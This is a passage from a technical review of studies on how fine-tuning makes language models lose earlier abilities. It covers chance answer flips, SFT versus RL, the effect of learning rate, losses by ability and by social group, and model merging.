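Some studies test a model several times and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. This makes luck much more important. A model that guesses among k options misses all of m independent attempts with probability (1 − 1/k)^m, so the chance that it is right at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

A model that guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly in one attempt. The chance of at least one correct answer rises to 58% with three attempts, 76% with five and 94% with ten. The attempts can also come from different checkpoints of one model, as long as its guesses vary between them.

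Chance also affects results on questions without answer options. Researchers sometimes say that training has given a model a new ability if the original failed every attempt at a problem and the trained version succeeds at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to two sets of 128 attempts on recent AIME problems by the same Qwen3-8B model, with no further training. In the first set it never solved 25 of the problems, and in the second it solved seven of those 25. Over 110 such comparisons, the rule wrongly counted 17.6% of the previously unsolved problems as new abilities.

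This happens because a model can fail 128 times in a row on a problem it sometimes solves. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of failing the first 128, and then a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

### Controls for counting flips

The most direct control is to rerun the unchanged model under the same conditions and count how many answers change. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applies this to systems that look up documents before answering. It measures how often answers change when the document collection grows, then subtracts how often they change between repeated runs on the same collection.

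For fine-tuning, it is best to rerun both versions, since one may be more variable than the other. Suppose a question's chance of a correct answer is p before fine-tuning and q after. The chance that it flips between the two versions is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The chance that it flips between two runs of the same version, averaged over the two versions, is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this from the first expression leaves:

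(p − q)²

So the flips in excess of chance measure how much the model's probability of answering each question correctly has changed, and large changes count most. A question that goes from always correct to always incorrect adds 1 to the excess. One that goes from correct 60% of the time to correct 40% of the time flips slightly more than half the time but adds only 0.04.

A single rerun gives only a rough estimate of how many answers change by chance, since the share ranged from 4.5% to 8.0% for Qwen3-8B. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* notes that two runs are not enough to distinguish ordinary variation from a temporary fault in the service that supplies the model.

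With enough runs, an evaluator can compare success rates instead of single answers. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least 59% were correct, and as unsolved if fewer than 41% were. Problems in between kept their previous status. Without training, 18.9% of greedy answers to the 1,163 problems had flipped, but only 0.8% of the problems changed status under this rule.

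Averaging over runs also makes changes in accuracy easier to detect. Wang finds that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more uncertainty to a comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two typical models from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

Fine-tuning also involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples, so one training run may lose different answers from the next. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model that classifies text, with five random seeds on each of several tasks. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Their figures imply that, for an average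 pair of runs, each run was right on about 2.6% of the questions that the other got wrong. The figure was about 10.5% on a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Xu and colleagues found that one training method lost from 0.55 to 1.53 answers for each one it gained, depending on the training seed. They recommend using at least three seeds. Rerunning a finished model shows only how much that model's answers vary, not which answers another training run would lose, so it cannot replace training with several seeds.

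The wording of the questions should also stay the same. When Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, its answers to the same question differed in correctness 17.2% of the time with two wordings and 6.6% of the time with one. Keeping the wording the same can be hard when one version of the model is only pretrained. Harmon and colleagues include worked examples in the prompts for such models, so that they answer in the right format, but not in the prompts for models that follow instructions. Some flips between the two kinds of model may therefore come from the different prompts, and rerunning each model with its own prompt would not reveal them.

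Free-form questions nearly eliminate lucky guesses because they offer no options to pick from. An evaluator can make a multiple-choice question free-form by removing its options, which would show whether the model knew the answer or merely preferred the right letter. Answers still vary randomly between runs, as the MATH-500 reruns show, and marking is harder because the program has to recognise a correct answer in whatever form the model writes it.

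## Fine-tuning experiments that measure the fall in average accuracy

Most experiments on forgetting in language models report only the change in average accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Much of what researchers believe about how badly models forget, and which training methods cause it, comes from these experiments.

### Five tasks in a row

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train models on five writing tasks, one after another: simplifying texts, replying to someone in an emotional situation, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences are related, and writing headlines. After each task, they tested general knowledge with MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), reasoning with six other benchmarks, and reading comprehension with school exam questions.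 They mainly compared four sizes of a model called BLOOMZ.

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% |
| 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the starting accuracy, averaged over the five stages of training. On MMLU, forgetting rose with model size, from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest. On reasoning, it was 6.7% for the smallest and 13.6% for the largest. They concluded that larger models forget more within this range of sizes.

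The MMLU figures don't really support the claim that larger models forget more. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and all four models ended within 1.2 points of that. The largest fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The reading questions also have four options, but every model stayed above chance on them. The 1.1B model kept 19% of its original margin over guessing and the 7.1B model kept 34%, so by this measure the larger model forgot less.

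A score near chance also means that many answers changed between right and wrong. If the 7.1B model's final MMLU answers were unrelated to its original ones, about 25% of all questions went from right to wrong and about 17% went from wrong to right by luck, producing the observed net fall of 7.5 points.

The fall in accuracy also depended on the starting model. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca-7B, which is the same model after training on varied instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 of Alpaca's instruction examples into the five tasks, a remedy similar to replay, LLaMA-7B ended at 30% on the humanities questions instead of 26.8%. They tried only one order of tasks and did not vary the learning rate, which later turned out to have a large effect.

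In *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Haque (2025) trained twelve models on four language tasks in sequence and also reported more forgetting in larger models of the same family. Qwen2.5's forgetting score was 0.23 at 0.5B, 0.51 at 7B and 0.94 at 14B. The score measures the fall from a model's best accuracy on a task to its final accuracy, so a model that learns a task better can lose more accuracy. The figures are probably totals over the four tasks, because one of the matching scores for learning is 1.12 and a single accuracy cannot exceed 1.

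### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Two studies compared SFT with RL and found that RL caused much less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, larger models wrote the example answers. For RL they used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, common misconceptions, instruction following and programming.

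Any such comparison depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each update. A high learning rate may teach the new task well but severely damage the model's other abilities, while a very low one may change nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average accuracy on the six benchmarks. For each method, they drew a curve through the best results to show how much earlier ability a model loses for a given gain on the new task.

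Models trained with RL improved at the new task with almost no change in their earlier scores, while SFT lowered those scores as accuracy on the new task rose. In mathematics, even small gains on the new task came with a sharp fall in earlier scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some earlier ability at first, but the scores dropped quickly as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and partly forgot how to open and close drawers.

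Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1B to 8B parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A 70B Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. Each fall reported below is an average over five tests of other abilities, including mathematics and safety.

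| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT fall | RL gain | RL fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative fall is a small rise. The differences are very large, but Chen and colleagues mostly used one group of settings for each model and method. They did try a lower learning rate for a version of SFT in which the model learns from its own correct answers. The model then forgot less, but it also learned less of the new task, even after ten passes over the data.

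### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues think forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure the distance with KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability after fine-tuning. For one prompt:

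KL = Σ π₀(y|x) × ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)], summed over all possible answers y

The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It grows quickly when the fine-tuned model very rarely gives an answer that the original often gave. If the original splits its probability evenly between two answers, a shift to 60% and 40% gives 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. The researchers average the divergence over prompts from the new task, so they can calculate it without testing any earlier ability.

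Because training language models hundreds of times is expensive, the researchers first tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting on a tiny network. The network was shown handwritten digits and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd, so it could answer correctly in many different ways. It had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

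A correlation like this could arise because harsh training raises both quantities. In a more convincing test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with RL. Only the labels had changed, so SFT itself had not caused the extra forgetting.

RL tends to keep a model close to the original because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. A and B earn the same reward for correctness, so ideally RL would keep their ratio and end at 80% A and 20% B. Among models that always answer correctly, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original (with the two models swapped in the formula). SFT on examples that all use B would push the model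 towards B, however rarely it gave that answer before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL reaches the closest solution under certain conditions, which they acknowledge neural networks do not generally meet.

Training on a model's own current outputs is called on-policy training. RL also differs from SFT in other ways, such as learning from incorrect answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers, but used answers written in advance by other models, forgot about as much as SFT.

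Chen and colleagues also think on-policy training is responsible, and they ruled out two other features of RL. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but forgetting stayed low without the penalty in every case except Llama on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL method that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less but also forgot little.

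Their own explanation comes from a simulation in which a model's answers are points on a line, and their probability distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new examples, while RL shifted the second peak to fit the new task and left the first mostly unchanged. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, since RL forgot slightly more than SFT when there was only one peak, and began to forget even with two when the new task was far enough away. The simulation therefore shows how RL could forget less, but not that language models work this way.

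Training a model on its own answers also isn't enough to prevent forgetting. When Llama 1B was trained on MMLU using correct answers it had written before training began, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it used the 70B model's answers. When the researchers had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, forgetting became mild or disappeared. If the on-policy explanation is right, a model has to keep writing new training answers as it changes.

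Chen and colleagues found less support for KL divergence as a predictor. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. In the MMLU comparison, the model that learned from its own answers had the smaller KL divergence but the larger fall in accuracy. However, they pooled three tasks, and the values for Countdown were often more than ten times those for the other two, so the correlation may understate how well KL divergence predicts forgetting within one task.

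### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting in these comparisons came from the training settings. They reran part of Chen and colleagues' experiment with the learning rates in its published training script, then repeated SFT with lower learning rates and smaller batches. The table gives the gain on the new task followed by the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

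| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, the same model, trained on the same examples with the same method, lost either 33 points or nothing, depending on the training settings. Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate for this model ten times lower than the one in their script, and Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting with the script's value. Gentler settings removed at least four-fifths of the fall in every row. RL still preserved more accuracy than SFT in the 1B model, even though Joshi and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT and tried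 only one group of settings per row for RL.

Joshi and colleagues' main experiment properly searched for the best settings for both SFT and self-distillation, but it did not include RL. Self-distillation is an on-policy method that can use the same example answers as SFT. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the example answer in its prompt. The other copy answers without it, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions, with seven learning rates, three batch sizes and three seeds. They chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine earlier abilities.

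| New task | SFT gain | SFT fall | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

With well-chosen settings, SFT did about as well as the on-policy method on chemistry and tool use, though the tool-use result is rough because the test has only 97 questions and the researchers used the same ones to choose the settings. The bar exam was an exception, where SFT lowered average accuracy by almost ten points even at its best settings. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a fall of no more than three points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5.

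The experiments also show how a developer could cause severe forgetting without noticing. Choosing the SFT settings by chemistry accuracy alone would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points in chemistry and lowered it by another 7.1 points elsewhere. Self-distillation had the same problem to a lesser degree. Nothing the researchers tracked during training, including the error on the new task and how far the weights had moved, gave warning of the forgetting. They don't report tracking KL divergence, an obvious candidate.

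Developers may not need to test all nine abilities for every combination of settings, which takes a lot of computation. In these experiments, three tests (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

Joshi and colleagues' chemistry result conflicts with *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 and found that high accuracy in chemistry required substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues used the same model and the same collection of chemistry questions and lost 1.4 points of average accuracy. Poor tuning doesn't easily explain the difference, because the settings that worked for Joshi and colleagues are among those Shenfeld and colleagues list for their search. The example answers may have differed, and the two groups averaged different sets of tests. Joshi and colleagues say they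 also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in a later paper on self-distillation by Shenfeld and others, and that they don't know why.

The four comparisons also differ in how much tuning each method received:

| Comparison | Combinations of settings for SFT | Combinations for the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT and RL | up to 80 | up to 10 |
| Chen and colleagues, SFT and RL | mostly one per model and task | mostly one per model and task |
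| Joshi and colleagues, Llama reruns | at least two | one |
| Joshi and colleagues, SFT and self-distillation | 21 | 42 |

Only Shenfeld and colleagues tuned both SFT and RL. They drew their curves through the best results on the tests they report, which favours the method with more attempts. SFT had more attempts, so the uneven search can't explain why RL did better. The evidence as a whole supports the claim that developers are less likely to cause forgetting by accident with RL than with SFT. It doesn't show that SFT has to cause severe forgetting, because in several of these experiments it didn't.

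### Results by ability

When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the bar exam with supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 71.6% on MMLU and from 72.3% to 52.9% in mathematics. In general, accuracy fell far more on tests that require the model to write a response than on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. At the highest learning rate, it fell by 20 to 49 points on the first kind and by 3 to 8 points on the second.

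Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, looked for such differences in seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 4B to 80B parameters. They fine-tuned each model on general material mixed with either legal or medical material, then tested it with about 19,300 items from 28 benchmarks. The tests cover both what the model can do, such as mathematics or answering in other languages, and what it does by default, such as how long its answers are or how reliably it carries out instructions. They report changes relative to the original model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.

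After training on legal material, the 80B Qwen model scored higher on two popular benchmarks, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.7% on instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Across the Llama models, supervised fine-tuning on legal material lowered multilingual scores by up to 29.4% but knowledge and skills scores by only 4.3%. Gemma's multilingual scores hardly changed, but its knowledge and skills scores fell by 11.3%, mainly in mathematics and programming.

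Some of the largest changes are hard to call forgetting. After SFT, Gemma's answers were 39.3% less wordy by the researchers' measure, and the model was much more likely to refuse tasks with incomplete instructions. Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model worse to use, and they accept that some changes are good or bad depending on the application. A lawyer may want shorter answers, for example, and a shorter answer doesn't show that the model has lost knowledge.

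When the researchers replaced the legal material with the same amount of general training data, some abilities declined less and others more, so the legal material itself was not the main problem. Model size didn't make a consistent difference either. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off for SFT at 3B, 7B and 14B parameters (though they cite Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less, the opposite of what that paper reports). These results, together with the chance-level MMLU scores in the 2023 experiment, make it unlikely that larger models forget more as a general rule.

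The study also complicates the on-policy explanation. Besides SFT, Thede and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on existing pairs of better and worse answers. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered the average score by 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT, even though neither method has the model write new answers as it learns. The researchers used a fixed training configuration, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of settings, as the gap between SFT and RL did.

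### Results by social group

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether the order of training matters. They took the pretrained Llama 2 7B and trained it on two tasks in sequence, one on safety or bias and one on science or common sense. They then swapped the order. Each task had 2,261 examples, and they ran each experiment with three seeds. The table gives accuracy on the first task before and after the model learned the second.

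| First task | Second task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social bias | School science | 98.0% | 54.6% |
| School science | Questions about social bias | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Recognising toxic statements | Yes-or-no common sense | 91.2% | 53.1% |
| Yes-or-no common sense | Recognising toxic statements | 61.1% | 51.8% |

Ung and colleagues conclude that models forget safety training more than other training. The first pair in the table supports this. The second pair is less clear, because both tests have two possible answers and guessing scores 50%. The common-sense score began only 11 points above chance, so it could not fall by 38 points. As a share of its margin over guessing, the model lost 92% in one order and 84% in the other.

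They also calculated forgetting separately for each of the 13 social groups in the safety tests and subtracted the overall figure. The largest gap was 10.1 points, for statements about Muslims in the third row of the table, where overall accuracy fell by 38 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although it partly determines which group comes out worst. Statements about Muslims had the largest fall after all three science and common-sense tasks, and the ranking of the other groups was also fairly similar.

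A higher learning rate for the second task increased forgetting of the first. Joshi and colleagues later found the same effect in newer models. A third, short round of training on 5% of the safety examples nearly restored the original accuracy. Like the quick relearning in the networks of the 1990s, this recovery suggests that fine-tuning had not erased everything the model had learned.

### When other scores rise and accuracy falls

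Developers often judge a fine-tuned model by measures that are easier to obtain than accuracy on a large test. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, re-examined a project that used a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory to adapt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for teaching computer science in Chinese. The developers kept the model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. They then looked for weak answers, generated new examples to correct them, and trained the adapter further.

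This worked by Zhang and Fan's own measures. The overlap between the model's answers and reference answers rose from 0.29 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI judge comparing the deployed version with the first adapter preferred the deployed version 87 times and the first adapter 39 times. But on 1,359 multiple-choice questions about computing and related mathematics, the original model scored 70.9% and the deployed version 67.9%. All six adapters that went through further rounds of training scored 2.4 to 3.8 points below the original. The one with the highest overlap score, which had probably learned to imitate the style of a textbook, had the largest fall.

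The losses were uneven here too. The deployed version fell from 76.6% to 66.1% on computer networks. It also lost 4.1 points on machine learning, although that was the largest subject in its training data.

The developers had also trained a new adapter from scratch, with larger batches, more adjustable weights and examples that another model had checked for accuracy. The judge preferred it 61 times and the deployed version 61 times, so the developers kept the deployed one. On the multiple-choice test, the new adapter scored 70.8%, almost the same as the original model. Another adapter, trained from scratch with the same settings but without the checked examples, scored 70.0%, not significantly below the original, so the checking may not have been essential to keeping accuracy up. It is unclear which of the other changes mattered, because both adapters had all of them.

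Unusually, Zhang and Fan report how many answers each version lost and gained compared with the original model:

| | Deployed adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | −2.9 points | −0.1 points |
| Lost answers | 135 | 50 |
| Gained answers | 95 | 49 |
| Retention | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Lost, of all questions | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Lost, after Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing | 6.8% | 0.8% |

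The deployed version's fall in accuracy is statistically significant by McNemar's test. The net loss was 40 correct answers, but 230 answers changed between correct and incorrect.

Random sampling can't explain these flips, because Zhang and Fan compared the probabilities each model gave to the four option letters instead of having it write out an answer. This also meant there was no long text in which small rounding differences could build up. Changes in how the model guesses could still explain some of the flips. The correction in the last row of the table removes most of the new adapter's losses, though it may remove too many if training left most of the model's guesses unchanged. The study covers one model and one small project, so the size of the fall may not be typical.

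### What researchers can conclude from the averages

Fine-tuning experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers control the training. Someone who compares two released models usually can't tell which of their many differences mattered. Joshi and colleagues changed only the learning rate and batch size, and got a 33-point fall with one choice and none with the other in three runs each, so those settings had to be responsible. Because settings can matter this much, an experiment that keeps them fixed can show that one way of running SFT caused forgetting in one model, but not that SFT causes forgetting in general.

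The averages give much less information about individual answers. With the limits derived from the accuracies before and after, the published results allow the following conclusions about losses:

| Study | Example | Lost answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | BLOOMZ 7.1B on MMLU | between 7.5% and 33.1% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Trade-off curves for averages of six tests | not recoverable |
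| Chen and colleagues | Llama 8B after SFT on MMLU, average of five tests | at least 38.5% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Qwen 7B on MMLU after SFT on chemistry | between 0.3% and 28.5% |
| Thede and colleagues | Relative changes in scores | not recoverable |
| Ung and colleagues | Social bias questions after school science | between 43.5% and 45.4% |
| Zhang and Fan | Deployed adapter | 9.9%, counted directly |

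In Ung and colleagues' result, the fall in accuracy is almost exactly the share of answers lost, because the model began with 98% of its answers right and could gain almost none. Averages are least informative about the training that seems safest. After SFT on chemistry, Qwen 7B scored 71.5% on MMLU, down from 71.8%, and Joshi and colleagues reasonably describe falls of this size as little or no forgetting. But with these scores, the model could have lost correct answers to almost none of the questions or to more than a quarter of them. Zhang and Fan's new adapter answered one fewer question correctly than the original model, yet it got 50 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly.

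## Comparing the same questions before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and Fan could count 135 lost answers because they kept the score for every question. Harmon and colleagues did the same for nearly 30 pairs of released models, each pair being a model and a version of it that developers had trained further.

### The models and the tests

Harmon and colleagues used models that developers had already fine-tuned, so their results describe training as it is done in practice. Some pairs show the effect of continued pretraining, in which developers give a pretrained model a large amount of text on one subject, such as code. Others show the effect of instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions. The rest show the effect of reasoning training, which uses worked solutions or RL to make a model write out long chains of steps before it answers. Some of the reasoning models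 started from a model that had only been pretrained, and some from one that already followed instructions.

The tests were 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and six sets of free-form mathematics problems. Harmon and colleagues split them into nearly 100 parts and grouped the parts into nine categories, adding a tenth for safety when both versions of the model follow instructions. Two of the category names are misleading. "Culture" contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, alongside two MMLU subjects.

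Every model took every test at least three times at a temperature of 0.6. The average losses usually varied by half a point or less between runs.

The prompt for instruction-tuned models asked them to reason step by step and then answer with a letter. On MMLU, the worked examples for pretrained models contained no reasoning, so those models had to answer immediately. This difference favours the instruction-tuned models and probably accounts for some of their gains over the pretrained versions, especially in mathematics.

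Losses and gains are percentages of all questions. For multiple-choice tests, they include Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses. The researchers call a loss below 10% low, one between 10% and 20% moderate, and one above 20% high. They also estimate how many questions the model answered correctly without guessing before fine-tuning, which is the most it could lose.

### Losses and gains in released models

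Three of the models show how different the results can be:

| Model | Training | Known before | Lost | Gained | Lost, of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction tuning | 69.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 11% |
| OpenMath2 8B | SFT on mathematics | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% | 53% |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | RL for reasoning | 79.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2% |

Someone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that instruction tuning had slightly improved Qwen2.5-14B. But the losses and gains were in different places:

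| Category | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 23.4% | 5.1% |
| Culture | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| Language | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Liberal arts | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| Science and technology | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Logic | 5.5% | 13.3% |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 6.2% | 17.8% |
| Mathematics, free-form | 2.8% | 21.6% |

Accuracy by category would have shown the decline in "Knowledge" and the improvement in mathematics. It would have shown little change in liberal arts, where 5.3% of the answers went from right to wrong and 5.6% went from wrong to right.

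The overall totals reported by Harmon and colleagues seem to leave out free-form mathematics, where reasoning training brings the largest gains. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gained 54.8% of the answers in that category. Its average gain is 15.5% over all nine categories and 10.6% without free-form mathematics. The reported total of 10.3% is close to the second figure. The totals are therefore better for judging side effects than for judging whether the training was worthwhile.

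INTELLECT-2 hardly changed. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training had little effect, since its scores barely rose even on mathematics, which the training was meant to improve. If so, comparing it with its predecessor is almost like testing one model twice, and the 1.3% loss roughly indicates how much chance variation remains after the correction in a strong 32B model. Pretrained models without instruction tuning may vary more, so chance could account for a larger part of the 8.0% that Qwen2.5-14B lost.

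OpenMath2 had the largest overall loss of any released model in the study. Harmon and colleagues list it with models that already followed instructions before the training in question, but its starting scores are identical to those of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. This makes it possible to compare three ways of training the same model:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Lost | Gained | Gained, free-form mathematics |
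|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill | 9.3% | 15.4% | 49.2% |
| OpenMath2 | 28.8% | 4.2% | 14.6% |

All three versions began with the same abilities and were tested on the same questions, so OpenMath2 must have lost so much more because of its later training. R1-Distill lost far less and still gained over three times as many correct answers as OpenMath2 on the free-form problems, so exceptional gains in mathematics don't explain OpenMath2's greater loss.

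### Training data and model size

Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning models trained on a mixture of subjects generally lost less and gained more than those trained on one or two. Four models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are a relatively fair test of this because they all follow instructions and got the same prompts.

| Fine-tuned version | Training data | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
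| s1.1-7B | Small set, mainly mathematics | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Large, mixed | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Large, mixed | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Large, code | 17.7% | 6.7% |

The model trained only on code lost the most, which is expected if a wide mixture works like replay by continuing to train the model's other abilities. But the s1.1 data were also narrow, and the model trained on them lost the least, so narrow training may do serious harm only when there is a lot of it. The two OpenThinker models also differ by four points, although both were trained on mixed data.

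The five models trained on small datasets lost between 2.6% and 7.7% of the answers, while those trained on large datasets lost between 1.3% and 28.8%. These results support the claim that fine-tuning on little data is fairly safe, but once there is a lot of data, the amount is a poor predictor of forgetting. They don't support the stronger claim by Harmon and colleagues that the amount of data has a clear, steady relationship with forgetting.

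Continued pretraining gave similar results. The code versions of Qwen2.5 lost 6.4% to 8.0% and gained 4.2% to 6.2%. The mathematics version lost 12.9%, and in liberal arts it lost 20.0% and gained only 1.6%. Different prompts can't explain these losses, because both models in each pair were pretrained models prompted with worked examples.

Larger models generally lost less. The table shows losses as a percentage of all questions and, in brackets, as a percentage of the questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

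| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction tuning | 8.5 (17) | 8.2 (14) | 8.0 (11) | 6.7 (9) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction tuning | 13.0 (27) | 10.9 (19) | 8.9 (13) | 8.4 (12) |
| Qwen2.5, s1.1 reasoning training | – | 7.7 (12) | 5.3 (7) | 3.9 (5) |
| Qwen2.5, continued pretraining on code | 6.8 (13) | 7.6 (13) | 8.0 (11) | 6.4 (9) |

As a share of all questions, the losses in the last row show no trend with model size, but larger models knew more to begin with and lost a smaller proportion of what they knew. Luo and colleagues concluded the opposite from MMLU scores that had fallen almost to the level of guessing.

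Some of the advantage of larger models may be due to chance. Lucky guesses that the correction misses could explain about one point of the difference between the 3B and 32B models, and smaller models may also vary more from run to run for other reasons. Together, these effects could account for much of the 1.8-point difference in the first row, but less easily for the 4.6-point difference in the second.

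### Averaging the weights of two models

A developer can try to undo forgetting by merging a fine-tuned model with its original, which means averaging their weights. Harmon and colleagues tried this with several 7B models and found that it did not work reliably.

Merging worked fairly well for OpenThinker. A merged model with weights of 80% Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20% OpenThinker lost 3.6% of the original model's answers on MMLU and gained 4.6%. The same mix with OpenThinker3 lost 26.0% and gained 2.2%. Many of this model's responses repeated the same words or numbers without reaching an answer, although neither of the models it was merged from had this problem.

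Harmon and colleagues suggest that merging fails when the two sets of weights are too far apart. Fine-tuning had changed OpenThinker's weights by 1.8% of their original size and s1.1's by 0.6%, and both could be merged. The change was about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for the code version of Qwen2.5, and merging damaged both. The explanation is plausible but rests on only four models. The researchers also averaged only two models at a time, while earlier studies that reported success often combined eight or more.

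### Answers the marking program could not read

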